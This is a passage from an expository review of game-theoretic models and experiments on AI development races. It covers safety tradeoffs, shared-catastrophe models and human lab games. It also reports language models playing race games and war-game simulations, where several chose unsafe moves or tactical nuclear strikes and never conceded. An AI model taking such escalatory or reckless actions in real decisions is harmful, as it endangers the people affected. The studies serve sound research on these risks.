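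This result differs from the 2013 one because of two assumptions. In this model, a laggard can act while the leader is still waiting, and knowledge makes the technology itself safer, whereas capability in the 2013 model only helps a team win. Roussel and colleagues, whose model of a pause appeared above, find both patterns: near parity, both states may race, but with a wider gap the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. In the laboratory experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people also tended to choose the unsafe option more when they were behind.

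Stafford and colleagues reach a more troubling conclusion about safety research. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version of the technology has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. The table shows what happens as the most powerful version becomes safer. The overall risks follow from the model's rules, assuming the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available.

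| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | about 4% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version at once | about 17% |

The improvement makes the race about four times as dangerous, because neither state was willing to use the powerful version when its risk was 22 percent. This is "risk compensation", as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. In this example, even cutting that risk to 6 percent would leave the overall risk at about 6 percent, still higher than before the research began.

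Safety research is less likely to increase risk when the competitors are bitter enemies. They may already be deploying their most powerful technology, and then any improvement in its safety reduces the risk. Safety research could therefore do the most good in the most hostile races, and do harm in milder ones where fear of an accident holds the parties back.

The example also assumes that the weaker version stays as dangerous as before. Research that made both versions safer would give the states less reason to switch to the powerful one. The result is a good reason to ask who will use a safety advance and how, but not to oppose safety research in general.

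Both findings also hold in versions of the model with more than two states. With three states, the safest arrangement is sometimes a tie, sometimes one leader with two laggards, and sometimes two leaders with one laggard. A rule such as "keep the race close" or "keep one country well ahead" would therefore be unreliable even if somebody could enforce it.

### Developers who copy success

All these models assume that the parties calculate their best choice. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume instead that developers copy whoever is doing well. In their simulations, 100 developers race in pairs over many rounds. Some always work safely, some never do, and some begin safely and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers spend nothing on precautions and work faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

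When the final prize is large and near, it matters much more than any income along the way. Suppose unsafe work is *v* times as fast as safe work and leads to a setback with probability *p*. Per unit of time, and counting the prize as 1, the expected rewards are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | (1 − *p*)*v* | (1 − *p*)*v*/2 |

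Developers are better off if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe when 1/2 > (1 − *p*)*v*/2, that is, when *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. But safe conduct spreads by imitation only if it earns more on average than unsafe conduct against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers end up working unsafely even though they would all earn more by being safe, so regulation is useful in this range. Above it, developers become safe without regulation, and below it they earn more by taking the risk.

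Adding teams widens the range, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. In the same calculation for five teams, safe conduct spreads only when the chance of a setback is above about 94 percent, while the lower threshold stays at 33 percent. More teams also make the race more dangerous in the 2013 model, although the two models use very different assumptions about how developers make decisions.

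When the prize is a long way off, regular income matters more than speed, and safe conduct usually spreads unless setbacks are unlikely and unsafe developers rarely get caught. Han and colleagues conclude that developers in a long race may be too cautious and governments should sometimes encourage them to take risks.

That conclusion depends on the model's definition of welfare, which is the developers' average earnings. In the main version, a setback harms only the developer that caused it. Sharing the damage among the racers doesn't change the results for short races, but the model still leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. The model therefore doesn't distinguish a 30 percent chance of losing one's investment, which may be a reasonable business risk, from a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills bystanders, which plainly isn't.

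### What the models leave out

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once and never sees what the others chose. Real developers can respond to one another, which changes the value of information. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop at any time. They find that both firms may race until disaster strikes if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped. In the related model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder when capabilities are hidden, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

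These results are compatible with the 2013 finding because they concern a different kind of knowledge. In the 2013 model, knowing how strong a rival is can tempt a team to cut corners on safety. The later results are about knowing that a rival has slowed down, which can make it safe for a team to slow down too. The 2013 model is therefore a poor argument against verification. But the same inspection might reveal both a rival's strength and its pace, and an agreement may need to offer the weaker party something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it.

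Safety work is also very simple in the 2013 model, where every step slows a developer by the same amount and prevents the same amount of risk. In practice, the first tests of a system probably find the worst faults with little delay, while later tests take longer and find less. If the chance of disaster is (1 − *s*)² instead of 1 − *s*, early precautions reduce risk the most, and the risk for five teams with no information falls from 60 to about 46 percent. Some safety work might even speed a developer up, if a system that reliably follows instructions is also more useful, and competition would then encourage that work.

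Customers may reward safety too. Doctors and patients strongly prefer medicines with a good record, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives this as one reason drug companies rarely race to the bottom, along with approval rules and liability. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can even delay a product, because firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience. But buyers mainly punish faults that they notice and that affect them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace. A small chance of a catastrophe is an extreme case, because customers may see no sign of it until it happens.

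Law could make a larger difference, as the 2013 model shows. With five teams, no information, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 20 percent chance of winning. If one team alone raises its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning falls to about 5 percent. If a common rule binds all five teams to 0.9, every score falls by the same amount, so each team keeps its 20 percent chance, and the risk of disaster drops from 60 to 10 percent.

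## Models of rivals who share one catastrophe

An accident at one AI company could destroy its rivals as well. Self-protection may not be enough to make every company careful, because a company that speeds up keeps everything it gains by arriving early, while much of the extra danger falls on others.

Suppose three companies are worth 100 each. A company that hurries takes business worth 5 from its rivals, but adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all three. Its own expected loss from the added danger is 2, so it gains 3 overall. Its rivals together lose another 4 from the added danger, a loss it has no reason to count. If all three hurry, none wins any business, and each has an expected loss of 6.

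### The hurdle for one more month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds this reasoning into a model of competing AI labs. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

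The danger rises with the capability of a lab's systems and with how fast that capability grows, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all the labs. Without a catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize worth Π. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

Gan then asks when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Let *V* be the amount by which an extra month for every lab would reduce the total hazard over the takeoff period. A racing lab accepts the delay only if *V* is at least

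*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers to be paid sooner. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + *NB*).

The formula comes from weighing what a lab gains and loses by finishing a month sooner:

- Its payoff arrives a month earlier, which is worth *r*.
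- Its odds of winning the prize improve, which is worth κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.
- It adds *V*/*N* to the hazard, because it is only one of *N* labs.

Setting the gains equal to the loss and multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle is only *r*. All the labs move together, so no lab's odds change, and the industry counts all of *V*. A racing lab's first term is *Nr* instead of *r* because the lab ignores what its rivals would lose in a catastrophe. Its second term is the prize money it hopes to take from the other *N* − 1 labs, which is no gain to the industry.

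In Gan's main scenario, *r* is 0.25 percent, the prize is worth three times *B*, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. *V* rises as labs put more compute into research, so the race is faster when the hurdle is higher.

| | *Nr* | κ(*N* − 1)π | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
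| Two labs | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

With three labs, a month of delay must remove 33 times as much hazard to be worthwhile to a racing lab as to the industry as a whole. With four labs, each puts everything except the compulsory 5 percent for safety into capability research, leaving nothing for customers, so a fifth lab can't make them go faster.

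The common rule in the last row is close to a ban on capability research. The labs still finish in under six years because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the 0.06 percent is a share of a compute total that grows nearly 3,000-fold. A milder rule that may delay the finish by at most 12 months reduces the risk much less. The best research share is then 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

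### What the figures rest on

These numbers apply to a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that three racing labs would spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that figure. The row for three labs therefore mostly reflects these assumptions, and the model's own results are the differences between that row and the others.

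The same caution applies to Gan's finding that the contest for the prize accounts for most of the race. If the prize no longer depended on speed, three labs would spend 0.33 percent of compute on capability research, and the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If the labs still competed for the prize but each counted its rivals' losses as its own, they would spend 3.1 percent and the risk would be 33 percent. They spend 50 percent only when they both compete for the prize and ignore their rivals' losses, because ignoring those losses multiplies every private reason to hurry, including the prize.

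Some of the results depend on how hazard changes with the number of labs. In the table, the labs' combined hazard at any given research share is the same however many labs there are, so each newcomer makes the others individually less dangerous. This helps isolate the effect of competition, but a new lab could well bring its own danger without making the others safer. If each lab carries a fixed amount of hazard, the formula gives hurdles of 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 percent for two, three, four and five labs, so each lab races hardest when there are three. In Gan's calculations for up to five labs, the total risk still rises with each added lab because there are more places for an accident to happen.

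A short takeoff causes a different problem by making delay less valuable. Delay gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. A shorter takeoff packs the same total danger into fewer months, so each month of delay adds more risk. If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle on 50 percent. With κ at its original value and a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, they still race, spending 95 percent.

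The starting level of risk matters more for how much the contest explains. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, a common rule still lowers that chance to about 4 percent, but the contest explains less of the difference. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, impatience and indifference to rivals' losses are enough to push labs past 50 percent without any contest. Low figures are plausible. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk were 5 to 10 percent, though a forecast for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general one.

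The case for going slowly also depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. If safety knowledge never grew, delay would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

### One careful lab, safer labs and open labs

Unilateral restraint helps in this model, but not much. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

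If one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2). Otherwise they speed up. With two labs this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 80 for ten. If one lab out of ten slowed down slightly, the other nine would therefore speed up unless the prize were worth more than 80 times the business that each lab keeps anyway.

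Compulsory safety spending reduces risk more than one lab's restraint, but the labs offset some of the benefit by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the risk to 54 percent. Stafford and colleagues found similar risk compensation, although in their example it was strong enough to increase the overall risk. When Gan adds a common rule on speed to the same safety spending, the risk falls to 4 percent. Gan concludes that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

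The most surprising result is that if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately and they all build on the same shared knowledge, the labs choose the same pace as they would under a common rule. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps it win the prize. Each lab's discoveries also make every other lab's systems more powerful, so it contributes to progress and to danger in the same proportion.

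This holds only if publication is complete and instant. A delay of a few months gives the discoverer a head start, and secret research restarts the race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings without publishing their own. The model's catastrophe comes from AI that its developers fail to control, so the model omits misuse, which publication could make much easier. The result supports the claim that the hope of a private lead drives the race more strongly than it supports publishing everything.

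### Does another rival always add danger?

Each new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume instead that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, so more firms means a smaller share for each. Firms still move more of the pool from safety to speed as their number grows. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The harm from adding firms therefore doesn't depend on newcomers increasing the industry's resources.

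Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though each expects to lose by building AGI. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. Building AGI first then has an expected value of 60 − 80 = −20. If a rival builds it first, a firm's expected value is −80. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects a rival to build it would rather have −20 than −80. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three researchers, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

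The critical number also affects policy on compute. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they spend enough of the extra on safety to make AGI less dangerous. Limiting their compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous. A convincing promise by one firm to be careful also leads its competitors to slow down, which is more encouraging than Gan's result, where their response depends on the size of the prize.

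An earlier paper by the third of these researchers reached a very different conclusion about the number of rivals. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more cautious. The paper begins with the fear among some physicists in the 1940s that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If any bomb above a certain explosive power could do so, only the most powerful bomb would matter, and a second bomb of the same size would add no danger. In the model, players choose how powerful to make their technology, and a catastrophe strikes if any of them passes an unknown threshold.

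A player that goes further than everyone else risks its own destruction, and that risk is just as bad with one rival as with nine. Its possible gain is smaller with nine, because a small step forward is less likely to beat them all. A sole developer would take no risk, because it would have nobody to beat.

For example, suppose the gain from winning is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, risk rises in proportion to power, and a 10 percent advantage in power multiplies a player's odds against each rival by 17. In the least dangerous equilibrium, two players accept a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. Polborn's formula gives 21 percent for ten players, but it accounts only for what a player would gain from a very small increase in power. At 21 percent, a player would still gain by increasing its power by 10 percent. Including larger increases raises the figure to about 34 percent,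 so having more players still lowers the risk in this example, but by much less.

The result also depends on newcomers being no more reckless than the existing players. In this model, the player that most wants to win sets the risk for everybody, because the others have to match it to compete. If one of the ten players valued winning three times as much as the rest, the chance of catastrophe would be about 58 percent. A larger group is more likely to include such a player.

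Gan and Polborn reach different results mainly because they assume different kinds of accident. If the danger comes from each lab's own mistakes, such as poor security or a badly supervised training run, every additional lab makes an accident more likely. If the danger lies in the technology itself, so that any system above a certain capability would escape control, a second lab at the same level adds little risk. AI could be dangerous in both ways. Polborn's result holds only if the second kind of danger dominates and newcomers are no keener to win than existing labs, which are strong assumptions to rely on when deciding whether to welcome more competitors.

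### Two firms that can respond to each other

In all these models, each party chooses its speed or its precautions once. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets two firms change speed at any time, so each can reward the other's restraint. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, and a firm's top speed is 1. A catastrophe can end both firms' profits, but only once the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle. Firms can race at top speed or "pace", which means keeping their capability level with safety knowledge.

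A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If the danger is a constant rate λ once capability has passed the safe level, there are three possibilities:

- When λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain pacing.
- When λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- When λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

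With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both pace, even counting the danger. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The range between them resembles a stag hunt. It exists only because a rival's progress hurts a firm, and the two boundaries would be equal if β were zero.

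Secrecy matters only in the middle range, where pacing depends on how long a firm can hide a new system before deploying it. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, pacing can continue despite a delay about seven times as long when λ is 0.9 as when it is 0.6, because greater danger makes the firms less tempted to cheat. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

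Fudenberg and Koh find a related benefit of quick detection in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again. A firm holds out longer than its rival to gain a lead after the rival stops. If it quickly detects that the rival has stopped, it has little time to build that lead before it stops too, so it has less reason to push further into danger to outlast the rival.

Both papers study only two firms. Neither tests whether the two would keep pacing while a third caught up.

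### When a worse catastrophe deters nobody

Greater danger favours restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in a race already under way it may have no such effect. Two rivals can each deploy AGI or let the other do it. AGI is worth *V* to the first to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs *I*, works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. A rival's choices are then worth:

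- *sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I* if it deploys first
- −(1 − *s*)*D* if it lets the other deploy

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *s*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice. Each rival prefers to go first once *V* is above *I*/*s*. But deployment is worth more than having no AGI at all only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

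If *s* is 0.8, *I* is 8 and *D* is 100, the region runs from 10 to 35. Raising *D* to 400 moves the upper boundary to 110 but leaves the lower one at 10, so a worse catastrophe doesn't make the rivals deploy any sooner in this model. More of the deployments they would make anyway become expected losses, as they are for the firms above the critical number in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

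A worse catastrophe speeds up deployment if a party believes it is safer than its rival. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 75. It then believes going first reduces the risk to everyone, and the value at which it deploys falls from 10 to 3.75 when *D* is 100. When *D* is 400, it would deploy AGI worth nothing just to keep its rival from deploying first. If both parties believe they are the safer one, fear of catastrophe makes both deploy sooner.

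Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure. If the loser received a quarter of the value of safe AGI, the rivals with equal safety would wait until it was worth 20 instead of 10, and with an equal split neither would want to go first. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of industry value from 50 to 25 percent also cuts the risk with three labs, from 75 to 49 percent. But a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to share.

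The stag hunt described earlier, in which a worse doom makes restraint easier, assumes that holding back can prevent the harm, whereas Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway. Both results are special cases of a more general one. Let *q* be the probability that somebody else deploys if a party holds back. The party then deploys once *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*. With the same numbers as before, this gives:

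| Chance that somebody else deploys | Party deploys above, if *D* = 100 | Party deploys above, if *D* = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 60 |
| 0% | 35 | 110 |

The size of the catastrophe matters in every row except the first. If restraint has even a 10 percent chance of preventing the harm, the prospect of a worse catastrophe can deter a rival from racing.

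Adding rivals moves a race towards that first row. If each rival independently holds back with probability 0.9 and *D* is 100, a party facing one rival waits until AGI is worth 32.5, while a party facing nine rivals deploys once it is worth about 20. The party with nine rivals deploys earlier because there is a 61 percent chance that at least one of them goes ahead.

The stage of the race matters too. Tan contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, who study countries deciding whether to start racing. The rivals in Tan's model are already racing and close to deployment. The same countries could start in a stag hunt and later reach the situation Tan models, in which neither believes the other would still stop.

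Even then, Tan's comparison probably understates the value of waiting. He treats a rival's deployment as immediate and exactly as dangerous as the party's own, but he also assumes that AGI becomes safer with more time for research. If a party held back, the world might gain some months of safety work before its rival was ready.

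## Experiments with people, simulation games and language models

Each of these models assumes a rule for how developers react to their rivals, such as calculating the best choice or copying whoever is doing well. Researchers can test these rules by paying people to play a game that simulates a race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. Their experiment uses a version of the game from the earlier work, led by Han, on developers who copy success.

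### A race for two pounds

Each player ran an imaginary company and raced against one other person online. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

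Players also earned a little in each round. If both played safe, each got 1 unit, and if both played unsafe, each got 2. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. Playing unsafe therefore earned a player more in any single round, whatever the rival did.

At the end of the race, the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything that player had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

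The table shows the units a player could expect to earn in a race of average length by making the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe | People's Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
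| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

If players can choose only between these two plans, the race is a stag hunt at both 60 and 90 percent. At 60 percent, Safe is the better plan only if a player thinks the rival is at least about 68 percent likely to be safe. At 90 percent, a 3 percent likelihood is enough.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60. They found no difference. They had also predicted that people's general attitude to risk would matter. To measure it, they had each player choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. These choices did not predict unsafe play.

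Some unsafe play made sense even at the 90 percent risk level. One Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who is always safe, and in a nine-round race it carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback. But a winner who was unsafe in 56 percent of rounds had about an even chance of losing everything. Unlike the developers in most of the models, many players were probably not working out their expected earnings.

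The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe more often, but the groups played at different times and differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In a regression that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in Unsafe choices between the groups is not statistically significant.

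### Answering a rival's last move

With their main predictions unsupported, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. They found two that bear on how races work:

- A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. The coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe would have a 65 percent chance.
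- A player who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. The coefficient is −0.296 for each step of the lead (p = 0.048), which multiplies the odds by about 0.74 and would lower a 50 percent chance to 43 percent.

The second result applies only to rounds that followed a safe move by both players. If a player had just made an unsafe move, the estimated relationship reverses, and each step of lead is associated with roughly 20 percent higher odds of another unsafe move. Across all rounds, position made no clear difference, so the paper's title is too strong.

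Exploratory results like these deserve less weight than predictions that researchers registered in advance, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck. The effect of being ahead is at most a hint, since it only just passes that threshold and fails (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out what each player did in the first round.

The effect of a rival's last move is more believable. It appears in every version of the main regression that includes it, and earlier experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma also found that people often copy their opponent. However, the researchers had originally planned a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that version, the coefficient drops to 0.282, which multiplies the odds by 1.3, and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). The rivals'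 moves also weren't random, so both players may have been reacting to something earlier in their race. A computer-controlled rival that played Unsafe at random would provide a cleaner test.

If people copy their rivals, this can encourage restraint as well as racing, because a safe move also makes the other player more likely to play safe. But the players could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee, so it is hard to know whether people would copy an unsafe move if they might lose their company by doing so.

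A bigger problem for applying the results to AI is that a setback took only the winner's earnings, so the experiment cannot test the models of a shared catastrophe. The players also couldn't talk or sign an agreement. Each was one person with two minutes to decide, whereas a company has a board, investors and safety staff who may disagree. There were also only two players, too few for an uncontrolled race as defined above.

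### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 a larger team that included both researchers had seven language models play the game as two-company races against copies of themselves (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
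| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people on average, but it didn't play like them. In a statistical model trained to predict the next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and people's races appeared in all of them. Almost every race by the two Claude models fell into two patterns, both of which began with a safe move on each side.

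The averages also don't show how the models responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest, which fits the expected earnings much better than people's choices do. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every risk level.

A short description of the company's executive could matter more than any of this. Describing the executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore produce a safe or a reckless race with the same model and rules by rewriting one sentence.

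Only the two small OpenAI models played baseline races among three, four and five companies:

| | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe far more often in these races than in pairs, but Pham and colleagues did not run matching two-company races, so the jump may have another cause. The payoff for safe play also fell as companies were added. If everybody plays Safe, each company earns 1 unit a round in a race of two, a third of a unit in a race of three and nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.2 in a race of five. These results therefore neither support nor contradict the 2013 model's prediction that more teams usually mean less safety.

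Position had a mixed effect in the larger races. With no description of its company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the executive was described as a keen risk-taker, the order reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. This is probably because unsafe moves put a company in the lead, so the leaders are mostly companies that were already reckless. This could also explain why, among people, being ahead was associated with more unsafe play after an unsafe move.

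It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested understanding on a different and fairly weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race after a round. The seven models in the main comparison may well do better, but they did not take the test.

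### Experts playing companies and governments

Games for experts can include more parties and let them negotiate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, is based on one such tabletop game, Intelligence Rising. Players act for the governments of the United States and China and for developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Over several turns, they decide what to do and facilitators work out the consequences.

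The paper draws on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years. Besides the races between companies and states mentioned earlier, the games often produced international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

The designers of any such game decide who the parties are, which technologies they can build and how dangerous those technologies will be. In this case they set out to simulate a race, so we would expect players to race, and their doing so is weak evidence that real governments would. Players' frequent attempts to limit the race are more interesting, but even these depend on how much the rules reward an agreement and how easily a player can cheat. Facilitators' accounts of the games are also imperfect, because facilitators run the games themselves and may remember the dramatic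 ones best.

RAND runs a different kind of exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the "Robot Insurgency" scenario. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which consists of the government's most senior security officials. According to RAND, they work out what a crisis means for the United States, discuss options their staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of such exercises across nine scenarios. Each run lasted two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per run on average.

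All of those players are on the same side. The exercises can show how American officials might argue about a crisis, but foreign governments do only what the scenario or the facilitator has them do, so the exercises are a poor test of whether two governments would drive each other to race. Even expert players differ from institutions, because real officials have to consider budgets, voters and their careers, and have more than an afternoon to change course.

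### Language models as governments

Researchers can run language models through many more simulated crises than officials would have time for. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated a world of eight nations, all controlled by copies of the same model, and ran the simulation with each of five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Over 14 turns, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. Military capacity rose with every model and in every scenario, including one that began without any attack.

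Those models are long out of date. Even at the time, rising totals were weak evidence of an arms race, as they were for Richardson's equations. The instructions gave the nations reasons to arm regardless of what the others did, since some aimed to change the world order and others to preserve it. A stronger test would be to freeze the other seven nations' forces and see whether the eighth stopped building.

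Newer studies have mostly looked at crises instead of build-ups, and their results differ sharply. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-sided nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64 percent for GPT-5.2 to 86 percent for Claude. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

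Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put single multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation. When asked whether a state should seek its own nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one in a single question. But a 2 percent chance in each turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 27 percent of games of average length. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of Payne's games, in which models were in a long contest that one side had to win and their opponents were escalating too.

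Some of Payne's games also had a deadline, which makes them more like a race to a finish line. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. This fits the idea that a party is most dangerous when it is about to lose for good. However, only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the difference.

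When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question from the benchmark five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. They have no answers from human experts to the same questions, so it is unknown whether the models are more or less warlike than the people they might advise.

The models were divided on arms control. GLM-4.7 declined to cooperate with an agreement in 72 percent of its answers, while ERNIE 4.5 cooperated in 59 percent. The question allowed only those two responses. When the researchers repeated a small sample of the questions and added the option "None of the above", the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which can be the most sensible answer in a stag hunt.

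## Naval races from 1889 to 1936

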